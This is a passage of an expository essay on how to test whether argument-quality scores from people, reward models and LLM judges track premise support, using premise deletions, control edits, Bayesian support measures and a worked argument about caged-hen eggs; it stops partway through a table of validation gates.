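# Testing Whether Argument Scores Track Support by Deleting, Swapping and Adding Premises

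## What does it mean for an argument's score to track support?

An argument is a set of statements in which some, the premises, give a reason to accept another, the conclusion. *Bad Arguments and Objectively Bad Arguments* (Hoffmann and Catrambone, 2023) uses nearly the same definition, which excludes the everyday sense of a quarrel. Support is how much reason the premises would give a reader to accept the conclusion if the reader accepted the premises. A reader can therefore think a premise is false and still see that it would strongly support the conclusion if it were true.

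Teachers, researchers and computer programs score arguments for quality. Such a score tracks support if it falls when an edit weakens the argument's support, rises when an edit strengthens it, and stays roughly the same when an edit doesn't affect it. A score could track support perfectly and still be a poor guide to whether the conclusion is true, because a well-supported conclusion can rest on false premises.

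Take an argument about eggs:

- P1: Caged hens suffer severely for most of their lives.
- P2: Causing severe suffering for a minor benefit is wrong.
- P3: Cheaper eggs are a minor benefit.
- P4: Caged flocks raise the risk of bird flu reaching people.
- Conclusion: Buying eggs from caged hens is wrong.

The first three premises are linked, meaning that they support the conclusion only together. Without P2, for instance, P1 and P3 state facts about hens and prices but no principle that would make anything wrong. P4 is an independent reason for the conclusion, based on the danger to people.

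The argument also leaves a premise unstated. P2 is about causing suffering, but the conclusion is about buying eggs, so the argument needs the premise that buying the eggs helps cause the suffering. Logicians call an argument with an unstated premise an enthymeme. Most readers probably supply the premise without noticing, though someone who doubts that a single purchase changes how many hens a farm keeps might refuse to. Two people who disagree about the score may therefore be scoring slightly different arguments.

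### Three criteria and fifteen dimensions

The best-known account of what makes an ordinary-language argument good comes from Ralph Johnson and J. Anthony Blair, philosophers who helped establish informal logic, the study of everyday arguments. Hitchcock (2014) recounts in *Groundwork in the Theory of Argumentation*, a review of Blair's collected papers, that they were sorting fallacies for a textbook in the mid-1970s when they settled on three basic mistakes: a problematic premise, an irrelevant reason and a hasty conclusion. Turning each mistake around gave them three criteria. The premises of a good argument are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and together sufficient for it.

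"Acceptable" here means worthy of acceptance, not widely accepted. P3 might not be acceptable for a family that struggles to afford food, even if most shoppers would accept it.

Removing a premise and checking whether the rest still warrant the conclusion is too crude a test of relevance. It works for an example Hitchcock borrows from the ancient Stoics: if it is day, it is light; it is day; grain is on sale in the market; so it is light. The premise about grain is clearly irrelevant, and the others warrant the conclusion without it. But a reader may well think that the other premises of the egg argument also support its conclusion without P4, even though bird flu is surely a relevant consideration. Hitchcock's own account handles this case better. Roughly, a premise is relevant if some set of at least potentially accurate premises would justify the conclusion with it but not without it.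 P4 is relevant on this account because one could add the premise that it is wrong to put the public at risk for the sake of cheap eggs.

Sufficiency is the criterion closest to support, but it doesn't specify how much support is enough. Hitchcock calls it a placeholder. A criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil court requires only the balance of probabilities, and no general rule sets the standard for an argument about eggs. *Relevance, Acceptability, and Sufficiency Today* (Blair, 2007) reviews thirty years of criticism and concludes that the three criteria still have a place, in "much-modified roles". The lack of a fixed standard is less of a problem for testing graders, because although it is hard to say whether P1 to P4 provide enough support, it is much easier to say that they provide more than P1, P3 and P4 do.

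Hitchcock credits Derek Allen with a more awkward objection, that a false premise does not count in favour of anything, so nobody can judge relevance or sufficiency without first settling what is true. The conditional definition of support avoids this objection because it concerns how much reason the premises would give someone who accepted them to believe the conclusion. That is a choice about what to measure, and Allen could reasonably reply that it covers only part of what makes an argument good.

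Researchers who wanted computers to grade arguments needed something more detailed. Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, surveyed the theories and organised them into a taxonomy of 15 dimensions. Overall quality is one of them. The other fourteen fall under logic, rhetoric and dialectic (the study of how discussion resolves disagreements):

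| Aspect | Main dimension | Sub-dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Cogency: acceptable premises that are relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to draw it | Local acceptability, local relevance, local sufficiency |
| Rhetoric | Effectiveness: success in persuading the audience | Credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriateness, arrangement |
| Dialectic | Reasonableness: helping to resolve the issue in a way the audience can accept | Global acceptability, global relevance, global sufficiency |

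The logical row repeats Johnson and Blair's three criteria. "Local" means that the question is about this argument and its own conclusion. Global sufficiency, by contrast, requires an argument to rebut foreseeable objections, and the egg argument contains no rebuttals.

Support therefore has its own dimension, local sufficiency, but in practice scores on the different dimensions overlap. Three experts scored 304 arguments from online debate sites on every dimension, and their scores for cogency and effectiveness correlated at 0.81. Local sufficiency alone correlated with effectiveness at 0.73. Perhaps well-supported arguments are more persuasive, or perhaps experts who find an argument persuasive judge its logic more generously. Correlations cannot settle which, and Wachsmuth and colleagues leave questions of cause and effect to later work. Either way, a single score for "quality" combines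 support with much else.

### Grading without an answer key

Four kinds of grader appear in this research. The oldest is a person, who might be a trained expert or a crowd worker paid per comparison. Essay-scoring programs learn to predict human scores from features of the text. Wachsmuth and colleagues describe one that learned from 1,000 student essays, and for that program "argument strength" meant how many readers the essay would persuade. A reward model scores another model's answers, and developers use the scores to select answers or to train that other model. An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score a text or to pick the better of two.

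These graders are hard to check because arguments don't come with correct marks. In arithmetic, a checker can at least compare the final answer with the known one, but there is no universally agreed list of moral conclusions. Even such a list wouldn't be enough to grade arguments, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Hoffmann and Catrambone attribute the difficulty to the premises. They think an argument's overall quality has no objective grade when people lack common ground on the values behind it. Their example is Nicholas Stern's 2006 case for strong climate policy, which weighs economic costs against benefits. Critics objected that it neglected ethical questions about harming the innocent and future generations. Since people live by different values, Hoffmann and Catrambone see no objective way to call the argument bad merely for being utilitarian.

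They do find something objective in it, however. Stern's conclusion compares the benefits of early action with the cost of doing nothing, so the premises have to address both. If either is missing, the premises cannot be sufficient, and any competent reader can see this whatever their values. Similarly, in the egg argument, a farmer and an animal-rights campaigner may never agree on P2, but they can agree that the argument is worse without it.

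Most evaluations take another route and ask how often a grader agrees with people. A recent example is Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*. They gave 12 openly available language models 13,952 pairs of arguments on 20 debate topics, not specifically moral ones, and had each model choose A, B or a tie on logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality. They then turned the choices into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every argument *i* a strength γᵢ such that

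P(*i* beats *j*) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ).

An argument of strength 3 should thus beat one of strength 1 in three comparisons out of four.

On logical quality, the best model, Llama-70B with a few worked examples in its prompt, matched the human choice in 53.0% of pairs. Random answers matched in 35.6%, and a rule that always answers "A" matched in 48.3%. The paper also reports Cohen's κ, which should correct for chance, but random answers score 0.288 on it when one would expect a score near zero, so the plain percentages seem safer. The model looks better on rankings, where its correlation with the human ranking was 0.479, against 0.153 for the always-A rule.

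These are not the strongest models of 2026, and a newer judge may well do better. How much better it could do is unclear, because only one crowd worker judged each pair, so we don't know how often a second would have agreed. Other data suggest that agreement may be low. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the three experts' agreement on local sufficiency for the 304 debate arguments was 0.27 on Krippendorff's α, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Undergraduates working from simplified definitions reached 0.35. With agreement this low, a grader that matched the ratings perfectly would be matching a lot of noise.

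### What agreement can hide

Noise is arguably a smaller problem than preferences that the raters share with each other and with the grader, because averaging over more raters reduces only the noise.

Length is the best-documented candidate. Wachsmuth and Werner (2020), in *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments*, trained simple programs to predict the experts' average scores on those same 304 arguments, testing each program on a topic left out of its training. One program used only length measures, such as counts of characters, words and sentences, and the ratios between them. On local sufficiency, the experts' rating of an argument's support from 1 to 3, its average error was 0.30. A program using all eight families of features, including vocabulary and style, also had an error of 0.30, while always guessing the average gave 0.39. Wachsmuth and Werner accept that a good argument may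 need some length, but they say the result calls the validity of the expert scores into question.

An argument with four good premises is usually longer than an argument with two, and it may deserve its higher mark. Experts who give longer arguments higher marks are therefore not necessarily counting words, but agreement figures look the same whether they are or not.

The evidence on whether LLM judges favor longer text is mixed, and none of it concerns moral arguments. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges compared summaries of news-style articles and chose the longer one in about 74% of decided pairs, though this could partly reflect longer summaries being better. The paper cites earlier work in which people also rated longer summaries higher. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), by contrast, all 21 judges showed a length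 bias below 0.011 on MT-Bench, a set of general chat questions, but the paper warns against assuming that the bias has disappeared under other instructions or on other tasks.

Fluency may also affect the scores, though the debate-site data give less evidence for this. Spelling and readability features alone predicted local sufficiency with an error of 0.37, barely better than guessing the average. But the experts' scores for sufficiency and arrangement correlated at 0.51, so a well-ordered argument may still get credit for support it lacks.

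Raters may also score an argument higher because they already agree with its conclusion, a tendency that psychologists call belief bias. Those who already avoid eggs from caged hens, for example, may find the egg argument stronger than its premises warrant. If a grader favors the same conclusion, perhaps because it learned from people like them, its scores will agree with theirs. Wachsmuth and colleagues list dependence on preconceived opinions as a central difficulty of the field, though they do not measure the size of the effect. They illustrate it with an argument against the death penalty that starts from an inalienable right to life, a premise some readers will not accept.

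Adding more machine graders does little to help, because models that learned from similar text can share mistakes as well as insights. In the study by Ocampo and colleagues, the rankings from Llama-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, which come from different companies, correlated with each other at about 0.83, but neither correlated above 0.48 with the human ranking. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) describes the same pattern in legal reasoning about human rights cases. Three LLM judges largely agreed on which settings produced better reasoning, but the paper concludes that they were consistent "with a shared model pattern rather than with human judgment".

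An intervention can separate the explanations. *Judging the Judges* (2026) does this for length, using general text. It compares how judges respond when an answer is padded and when part of its content is cut. A judge that responds only to length should favour the longer version both times, while one that responds to quality should favour the complete answer over the truncated one and give no credit for padding. Three of the five judges leaned towards the padded answers but also chose the complete answer over the cut one at least 88% of the time, so they seem to respond to both length and quality. A Claude model marked padding down slightly and chose the complete answer 96% of the time. Counting how often these judges agree with people would not have shown these differences.

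The same approach works for support. Suppose a grader gives the egg argument 8 out of 10, and a tester then deletes P2, changes nothing else, and asks for a new score. The tester knows that the argument now has less support, even without knowing whether it is wrong to buy the eggs. If the score stays at 8, it did not depend on the support that P2 provided. A drop to 5 is encouraging but ambiguous, because the argument also became shorter. The tester therefore also needs a control edit that removes about as many words without affecting the support, such as cutting an aside about the colour of the cartons from a longer version of the argument. If the score drops just as far after that cut, it is tracking length.

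## How should support change when an argument is edited?

Deleting P2 from the egg argument should lower its support. The effect of other edits is less obvious, such as deleting P4, softening "severely" to "occasionally" in P1, or reversing the conclusion. For each edit, the tester has to work out beforehand which way support should move and, if possible, how far. Informal logicians have been deleting premises for about fifty years to diagram arguments, and many of the problems they encountered also arise when testing graders.

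### Informal logic's deletion tests

An argument diagram shows which premises support a conclusion together. In *The Linked-Convergent Distinction* (2014), Hitchcock credits the term "linked" for such premises to the philosopher Stephen Thomas, who took "convergent", the term for independent reasons, from an earlier textbook by Monroe Beardsley.

*Argument Structure And Disciplinary Perspective* (Freeman, 1998) illustrates the difference with two moral arguments. The first gives four reasons against the death penalty for murder: no evidence shows that it deters murderers, it cannot bring the victim back, nobody can undo a wrongful execution, and it signals that brutality is an option for the state. If evidence of deterrence turned up, the other three reasons would still make a case against the death penalty. The second has two premises: capital punishment signals that brutality is an option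 for the state, and brutality must never be an option. If some method of execution turned out not to be brutal, the remaining premise would give little reason to oppose that method.

Freeman imagines that a premise is false. A reader can also suspend a premise, treating it as neither known to be true nor known to be false. In either case, the reader can require that the conclusion lose all its support before calling the premises linked, or require only that it no longer have enough. Combining these choices gives four tests, which Douglas Walton collected in a 1996 book. *Identifying Linked and Convergent Argument Structures* (Yu and Zenker, 2022) reviews them. Irving Copi and Carl Cohen's logic textbook uses falsity and the loss of all support, while Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst use suspension and insufficient support.

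A fifth test compares degrees of support. In Thomas's version, premises are linked if removing one leaves the conclusion more weakly supported. This definition is too broad. For example, someone might argue that a man has been swimming because his swimming suit is wet and his hair is plastered down. Removing either clue weakens the support, so Thomas's version counts them as linked, but most people would call them independent reasons. Malcolm Acock therefore proposed that premises are linked only if their combined support exceeds the sum of what each gives separately.

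Thomas's version is still the most useful one for testing graders. It fails to separate linked premises from independent reasons because removing either kind usually lowers support. So a tester who only needs to know whether support should rise or fall can often skip classifying the premises, which matters mainly for predicting how large the drop should be.

### Where the deletion tests go wrong

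Unstated premises cause the most trouble. Suppose someone argues that the man has been swimming because his suit is wet and a wet suit implies swimming. These premises look linked, which on most of the tests means that the wet suit is not enough by itself. But it was supposed to be enough by itself when it appeared next to the plastered hair. Yu and Zenker call this the inconsistency problem. The natural fix is to let readers supply the rule about wet suits in both arguments whenever it is missing. But then they can also supply it after a tester deletes it, so the premises that looked linked no longer depend on each other.

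The result can also depend on which premise the analyst suspends. Yu (2025), in *The Argument Scheme-based Approach to Argument Structure*, considers an argument in which one premise is sufficient alone and the other is not. Suspending the strong premise makes the argument look linked, while suspending the weak one makes it look convergent. Yu instead counts argument schemes, which are common patterns such as the appeal to expert opinion, and classes an argument as linked if it fits only one scheme and fits it only once. Because this method doesn't judge support, it can't be used to predict how far support should fall. Making a separate prediction for each premise seems simpler.

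Goddu (2006), in *Against Making The Linked-Convergent Distinction*, doubts that the form of an argument reveals which premises a critic needs to refute. Take the argument that a die is red and shows an odd number, so it is a cube. How much each premise matters depends on which dice there are. Goddu's own numbers need a small repair, because all the four-sided dice in the example have only even numbers, so an odd number alone already proves that the die is a cube. The following two bags make the same point, if someone draws and rolls a die at random and every cube has the usual numbers from 1 to 6:

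| | Bag 1 | Bag 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cubes | 1 red | 8 red, 8 blue |
| Four-sided dice, even numbers only | 8 red | 1 red, 18 blue |
| Four-sided dice, odd numbers only | 8 blue | 1 blue |
| Chance of a cube, with no premises | 6% | 44% |
| Given only that the die is red | 11% | 89% |
| Given only that the number is odd | 6% | 89% |
| Given both | 100% | 100% |

The argument is worded identically for both bags, but each premise on its own gives little or no support in bag 1 and strong support in bag 2. Deleting a premise lowers support by about 90 percentage points in bag 1 and 11 in bag 2. Background facts can therefore greatly change the size of the expected drop without changing its direction.

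Some deletions should not reduce support, such as cutting the premise about grain from the Stoics' argument that it is light outside. But doubting a premise can reduce support more than omitting it. Hitchcock gives the example of an argument that physicians should not deceive patients about their health. Its first premise is that people would agree that publicly allowing such deception has worse consequences than forbidding it. Its second is the general moral premise that breaking the moral rule against deception is unjustified when people would agree on this. A reader who finds the second premise questionable should take the argument to give weak support at best, but might reasonably think that a version without that premise gives moderate support. A tester should therefore not expect replacing a premise with a dubious one to have the same effect on support as deleting it.

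Yu and Zenker mainly object that all these tests are circular. Analysts want to know an argument's structure so that they can evaluate it, but they have to evaluate its support to find the structure. People who test graders have a similar problem, because they must judge how an edit changes support before they can check whether a grader's score reflects the change. I think this is less of a problem for them, since they can use only edits whose effect on support is easy to judge.

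### Two measures of support

Predicting sizes as well as directions requires numbers. Let C be the conclusion and E the premises. Godden and Zenker (2016), in *A probabilistic analysis of argument cogency*, measure support by how much accepting E would raise a reader's credence in C, where a credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1:

P(C | E) − P(C).

P(C) is the reader's credence before considering the premises, and P(C | E) is the credence the reader should have after accepting them. If P(C | E) − P(C) is zero, E is irrelevant to C. If it is negative, E counts against C.

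The likelihood ratio instead compares how probable the premises are if the conclusion is true with how probable they are if it is false:

P(E | C) / P(E | not C).

A premise is irrelevant to a conclusion when its likelihood ratio is 1. Godden and Zenker imagine someone who offers a coin's landing heads as a reason to think that it landed at an even hundredth of a second. The probability of heads is 0.5 whether or not it did, so the ratio is 1 and heads doesn't support the conclusion. A ratio of 3 would triple the odds, taking a reader from even odds to 3 to 1, or a credence of 0.75.

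The likelihood ratio is awkward for moral arguments because it involves asking, for example, how probable it would be that caged hens suffer if buying their eggs were wrong. But one can get the same number by dividing the reader's odds on the conclusion after accepting the premises by their odds before.

Both measures differ from how believable the conclusion ends up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on confirmation gives the example of a positive test for a very rare disease. The test supports the diagnosis by making it more probable than before, even though the patient probably still doesn't have the disease. Conversely, a grader that rated only how believable the conclusion ends up would give high marks to any argument for a conclusion it already believed, which is one form of belief bias.

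If an edit changes only the premises, P(C) stays the same, so support rises or falls with P(C | E) on both measures. The encyclopedia describes this link between confirmation and final probability as a cornerstone of probabilistic theories of confirmation.

The measures can still disagree about how much support an argument gives. Suppose one argument raises a reader's credence from 0.5 to 0.6 and another raises it from 0.9 to 0.98. The first gives more support on the difference measure, 0.10 against 0.08, but less on the likelihood ratio, 1.5 against about 5.4. Fitelson (1999), in *The Plurality of Bayesian Measures of Confirmation and the Problem of Measure Sensitivity*, warns that many arguments about confirmation depend on the choice of measure, and that this often goes unacknowledged. Philosophers have not settled on one measure, so it is safer to predict that a deletion should lower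 a score than to predict that it should lower the score more than some other edit does, at least when the two edits concern different arguments.

### The egg argument in numbers

Readers rarely accept premises completely. Godden and Zenker handle partial acceptance with a rule from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, which averages the credence the reader would have in C if the premises were true and the credence if they were not:

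new P(C) = P(C | E) × new P(E) + P(C | not E) × new P(not E).

This example sets P4 aside for now and assumes a reader who grants that buying the eggs helps cause the hens' suffering. The reader has a credence of 0.9 in P1 (the hens suffer severely), 0.8 in P2 (causing severe suffering for a minor benefit is wrong) and 0.9 in P3 (cheaper eggs are a minor benefit), and treats the three as independent. The reader's credence in the conclusion is 1 given that all three are true and 0.3 given that at least one is false, perhaps because there could be other reasons not to buy the eggs.

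The probability that all three premises are true is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648. The credence in the conclusion is then

1 × 0.648 + 0.3 × 0.352 ≈ 0.75.

If P2 is deleted, readers have to rely on what they already thought about causing suffering for minor benefits, so two readers can reach different levels of support without either making a mistake. Someone with a credence of 0.5 in that principle gets 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.405 for all three premises and 0.405 + 0.3 × 0.595 ≈ 0.58 for the conclusion. Someone who supplies P2 unprompted at 0.8 stays at 0.75.

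If the deleted premise is obvious, an unchanged score is weak evidence against a grader. This seriously limits deletion tests on moral arguments, whose principles are often platitudes that people leave out because everyone can fill them in. A tester can reduce the problem by deleting premises that few readers would supply.

Telling the grader to treat every stated premise as true also helps, because this is closer to the definition of support. The complete argument then makes the reader certain of the conclusion. Without P2, the reader whose credence in P2 is 0.5 reaches only 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65, and the reader whose credence in P2 is 0.8 reaches 0.86. Deleting P2 now lowers both readers' credence in the conclusion, and only a reader who was already certain of P2 would see no difference.

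Deleting P4 works differently, because the risk of bird flu matters even if the argument about suffering fails. If P4 raises the reader's fallback credence from 0.3 to 0.5, credence in the conclusion with all four premises is 0.648 + 0.5 × 0.352 ≈ 0.82. Deleting P4 returns it to 0.75. Deleting P2 instead lowers it to about 0.70 for the reader who is unsure about the principle. If the grader treats the stated premises as true, deleting P4 should make no difference, because P1 to P3 already make the conclusion certain. That is a generous assumption, since few real moral arguments leave no room for doubt once one accepts their premises.

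Some philosophers would question even the drop from 0.82 to 0.75. Hitchcock describes a dispute between John Pollock, who doubts that separate arguments for a conclusion add up, and Marcin Selinger, who thinks they do. For Pollock, a conclusion is only as well justified as the strongest argument makes it. Under Selinger's formula, two independent arguments that each make a claim acceptable to degree 3/4 together make it acceptable to degree 7/8. Hitchcock sees this as an unresolved conflict of intuitions. I would put more weight on how a grader responds to losing P2 than to losing P4, since this dispute affects only how the score should change when P4 is removed.

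### Estimating sufficiency with a language model

The credences in the egg example are invented, and it would be slow to collect real ones for hundreds of arguments. Liu, Feng and Chang (2024), in *Casa*, use a language model to estimate whether premises are sufficient. They borrow their measure from Judea Pearl's work on causation. The probability of sufficiency is

P(C would hold if E were introduced | E and C both absent).

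The probability of sufficiency starts from situations where the conclusion is false, so an argument gets no credit for a conclusion that was true anyway. Its counterpart, the probability of necessity, starts from situations where E and C are both present. *Does Reasoning Emerge?* (2024) explains it as the probability that the outcome would be different if E were absent. Deleting a premise is more like a test of necessity, and adding one is more like a test of sufficiency. In the egg argument, P4 could be close to sufficient without being necessary, because the hens' suffering might make the purchase wrong even without a risk of flu.

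Liu and colleagues illustrate their method with the argument that you shouldn't trust Donald's views about politics because he is an alcoholic. It has four steps:

1. **Extract the claims.** The method splits the text at punctuation marks and conjunctions. A language model picks out the conclusion, and the remaining claims count as premises.
2. **Imagine situations without them.** A rule-based program negates the premise and the conclusion. The language model then writes three contexts in which Donald isn't an alcoholic and you should trust his views. In one, his views come from personal experience and observation, and his sober perspective has shaped them.
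3. **Introduce the premise.** The model revises each context so that Donald is an alcoholic, but keeps whatever this would not change. The sober perspective disappears, while the experience and observation stay.
4. **Check the conclusion.** A separate model, trained to judge whether one text supports or contradicts another, compares the conclusion with each revised context. The average over the contexts estimates the probability of sufficiency, and a majority vote gives the verdict.

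Donald's views still rest on experience and observation after the revision, so his drinking alone isn't enough to dismiss them. On two collections of fallacious and sound arguments, the method was more accurate than asking the same language models directly.

For an argument with several premises, Liu and colleagues check each premise while holding the others true. To check P2, the model would have to describe situations in which hens suffer severely and cheaper eggs are a minor benefit, but P2 is false and buying the eggs isn't wrong. It would then add P2 and check whether the purchase becomes wrong. This is close to deleting a premise and putting it back.

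The method fits some arguments better than others. Wetting a man's swimming suit doesn't make it true that he has been swimming, so a strictly causal measure would call the wet suit insufficient even though it is decent evidence. The method is also hard to apply to moral principles. It is easy to imagine hens that don't suffer, but much harder to imagine a situation in which causing severe suffering for a minor benefit is fine. Many philosophers think that basic moral principles couldn't have been false, and if they are right, there is no such situation to sample. The calculation also fails for P4 if P1 to P3 guarantee the conclusion, because then there is no situation in which they are true and the conclusion is false.

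Even for ordinary causes, a standard causal model sometimes determines only a range for the probability of sufficiency, as in the examples from Pearl recounted in *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (2024). Liu and colleagues get a single estimate by relying on the language model's common sense for the missing information. That may be good enough for giving students feedback on essays, one of the uses they try. It is riskier for predicting how an LLM judge should respond to an edit, because the model making the prediction and the judge could make the same mistakes.

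*Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) applies similar measures to the steps of a language model's written reasoning. The method replaces a step, lets the model continue from there and compares the new answer with the correct one. Moral arguments don't allow this comparison with a correct answer.

### Expected movements

For the edits a tester is most likely to make, the predictions are as follows:

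| Edit | Expected support | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a linked premise, such as P2 | Falls, often a lot | Readers supply the premise themselves, or it was redundant |
| Delete an independent reason, such as P4 | Falls, usually less | The other premises are already conclusive, or separate reasons don't add up |
| Weaken a premise, such as changing "severely" to "occasionally" | Falls | The argument only needed the weaker claim, or readers doubted the stronger one |
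| Swap a premise for one from another argument | Falls | The replacement also supports the conclusion |
| Add an irrelevant reason | Stays the same | Readers see a connection that the tester missed |
| Reverse the conclusion | Premises that supported the old conclusion count against the new one | The premises gave little support to begin with, or the new conclusion isn't the exact opposite |

Weakening a premise can lower an argument's support for its conclusion while raising a reader's credence in that conclusion. Suppose P2 had claimed that causing severe suffering for a minor benefit is *always* wrong, and that a reader gave this a credence of 0.5. Changing "always" to "usually" might raise that credence to 0.95 but lower the probability of the conclusion, if all the premises are true, from 1 to 0.9. The reader's credence in the conclusion still rises from 0.58 to about 0.76, because the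 argument no longer depends on a claim they doubt. A grader who gives the softened version a higher mark may be responding to the acceptability of its premises, which is also part of what makes an argument good.

Replacing a conclusion with its exact negation gives an unusually precise prediction. Since P(not C) = 1 − P(C), premises that raise the credence in C by 0.3 must lower the credence in its negation by 0.3. The encyclopedia quotes John Maynard Keynes's remark that an argument is as near to proving a proposition as to disproving its contradictory.

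The prediction doesn't hold for conclusions that conflict but aren't negations of each other. Evidence that antibiotics failed to cure an infection can support several viral diagnoses at once, even if only one can be correct. Evidence that the current sentence for burglary fails to deter burglars could support a longer sentence or a shorter one. A tester who changes "the sentence should be longer" to "the sentence should be shorter" might therefore find that the premises support both. The negation, "the sentence should not be longer", makes a better test.

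### Can the same reason count for and against?

Researchers in gradual argumentation compute the strength of each argument in a network from the strength of its supporters and attackers, and they state some of these expectations as axioms. Under a typical monotonicity axiom, adding a supporter never makes an argument weaker and adding an attacker never makes it stronger. But to apply this axiom, someone first has to decide which considerations are supporters and which are attackers.

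The philosopher Jonathan Dancy argues that whether a consideration counts for or against something cannot be decided once and for all, because it can change with context. Philosophers call this view holism about reasons. For example, the fact that something looks red is normally a reason to believe that it is red, but for someone who knows they have taken a drug that makes blue things look red, it is a reason to believe that the thing is blue. Dancy thinks the same is true of moral reasons. The pleasure an act would bring is usually a reason to do it, but a torturer's pleasure arguably makes the torture worse.

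A tester could add to the egg argument the premise that fewer hens would exist if people stopped buying these eggs. This would be a reason to keep buying if the hens had good lives, but it looks more like a reason to stop if they suffer severely for most of their lives, as P1 claims. The premise therefore has no fixed effect on support, and a tester who assumed one would mark some graders wrong for responding correctly.

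I don't think this defeats the tests, because they don't require a premise to shift support in the same direction in every argument. The prediction about P2 applies to this argument, with P1, P3 and the conclusion in place. It doesn't imply that a principle about suffering would strengthen every argument that included it. The measures of support also allow a premise's effect to vary with context. Godden and Zenker note that one piece of information might support a claim, but not when combined with a second piece. Hitchcock likewise defines relevance as counting for or against a conclusion "in context".

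Holism does make the tests more laborious. When a program adds the same premise to a thousand arguments, support may not be supposed to move the same way in all of them, so somebody has to check the predictions, or at least a good sample. People will also sometimes disagree on moral grounds about which way support should move. The farmer and the animal-rights campaigner who agree about deleting P2 may well disagree about whether it matters that fewer hens would exist, and in which direction, so P2 is a good premise to test with and the premise about the number of hens is a poor one.

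## How is a perturbation test built and scored?

Engineers often have to test software without knowing the right answer. They may have no independent way to find the shortest route through forty towns, for example, but they know that closing a road should never make that route shorter. If a route planner returns a shorter route after a road is closed, it has a bug. Engineers call this a metamorphic test. It checks how two outputs relate, so it works even when nobody can say whether either output is correct, as is usually the case with scores for moral arguments.

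Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, applied the idea to language software with a method called CheckList. An invariance test changes something that should not affect the output. A directional expectation test changes something that should move the output in a known direction. They ran many of these tests on programs that rate how positive a text is, using tweets about airlines. Swapping one place name for another should make no difference, but it changed the prediction of Google's commercial model in 20.8% of cases. Adding a sentence such as "You are lame" should not make a tweet more positive, but Google's score rose by more than 0.1 in 34.6% of cases. Neither test required labeled tweets.

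A year later, *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) applied the method to programs that score text. It has 34 kinds of edit, each aimed at one criterion. For example, dropping small words like "the" and "of" should lower the fluency score.

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) took a similar approach to ten existing datasets. Experts made small changes to test items, usually ones that altered the right answer, and a model counted as consistent on a set only if it answered every version correctly. In one dataset, the point that school uniforms emphasise social divisions counts against the claim that uniforms should be worn, but changing "worn" to "banned" makes the same point support the claim. Performance fell by up to 25% on the edited items. Gardner and colleagues advise against choosing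 edits based on where a particular model fails, because the test then reflects that model's quirks. They also warn that contrast sets "only have negative predictive power", meaning that they can reveal flaws in a model but can't rule them out, since nobody can write every possible edit.

CheckList's test with negative phrases fails a model only if the score rises, so a model passes even if the phrases don't affect its score. That rule doesn't suit tests of support, because a grader that gave every argument 7 out of 10 would pass every such test. A tester who deletes P2 from the egg argument therefore has to require that the score falls.

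### Building a test for the egg argument

The tester first labels every sentence. P1 to P3 are linked, P4 is an independent reason, and the last sentence is the conclusion. The control deletion removes an aside about the cartons, which the tester must first add. P2 ("Causing severe suffering for a minor benefit is wrong") has nine words, so the aside might be a nine-word sentence such as "Egg cartons are usually grey, green or pale blue."

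The tester makes three new versions of this longer original. One lacks P2, one lacks the filler, and one makes all the same claims in different words. Each version has only one edit, because if the tester deleted P2 and also softened P1, nobody could tell which change had moved the score.

People then have to confirm that each edit did what the tester intended. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLM judges notice when a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence, for example when the claim that a method may work in one river basin is changed to the claim that it works in all of them. One family of models wrote the edits, a second screened them and a third acted as judges. Three annotators decided whether each edit made the claim stronger, without knowing which of the two sentences was the edited one. Chen and colleagues dropped any type of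 edit on which the annotators' average agreement was below 75%, and any single edit that most annotators did not read as intended.

Of 288 edits meant to change the verdict, 246 had the intended effect according to most annotators. Only 96 of 190 control edits passed. Two of the five control types failed completely, and both made sentences longer. The model had padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which annotators read as extra claims. In a moral argument, such a phrase appeals to common opinion, so it might well add support. With an automatic filter for these phrases, the share of padded items that most annotators thought had changed in meaning fell from 67.4% to 10.9%. Even then, one annotator thought that a more precise description changed what a sentence claimed, while the other two almost never did. Control edits therefore need as much checking as premise deletions.

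For the egg argument, the checkers would see the original beside each edited version, in random order, and say which gives more reason to accept the conclusion if its premises are true. They should also say whether each version reads naturally. *Mind the Gap* (Stahl, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used a three-point scale for this, with the lowest mark for problems such as a pronoun that refers to nothing or an abrupt change of theme.

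Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, set out the checks more formally, though for answers to factual questions. They planted one false claim in a set of source passages, had language models answer a question from the altered passages, and asked LLM judges to check the answers against the original passages. A planted claim had to pass five gates, most of which have a counterpart for a deleted premise:

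| Gate | Requirement for a planted claim | Counterpart when deleting P2 |
|---|---|---|
| Type validity | The rewrite keeps the grammar and the kind of value, such as a number for a number | The remaining text is grammatical |
| Answer causality | A faithful answer would change | The argument has less support without P2 |
| Global consistency | Every rewritten passage supports the new claim and none supports the old one | No other sentence restates P2 |
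| No leakage | The old value and any wording that reveals it are gone | No leftover phrase such as "this principle" points to P2 |
| Contradiction | The original passages support the old claim and contradict the new one | None for a deletion, but a reversed conclusion must contradict the old one |

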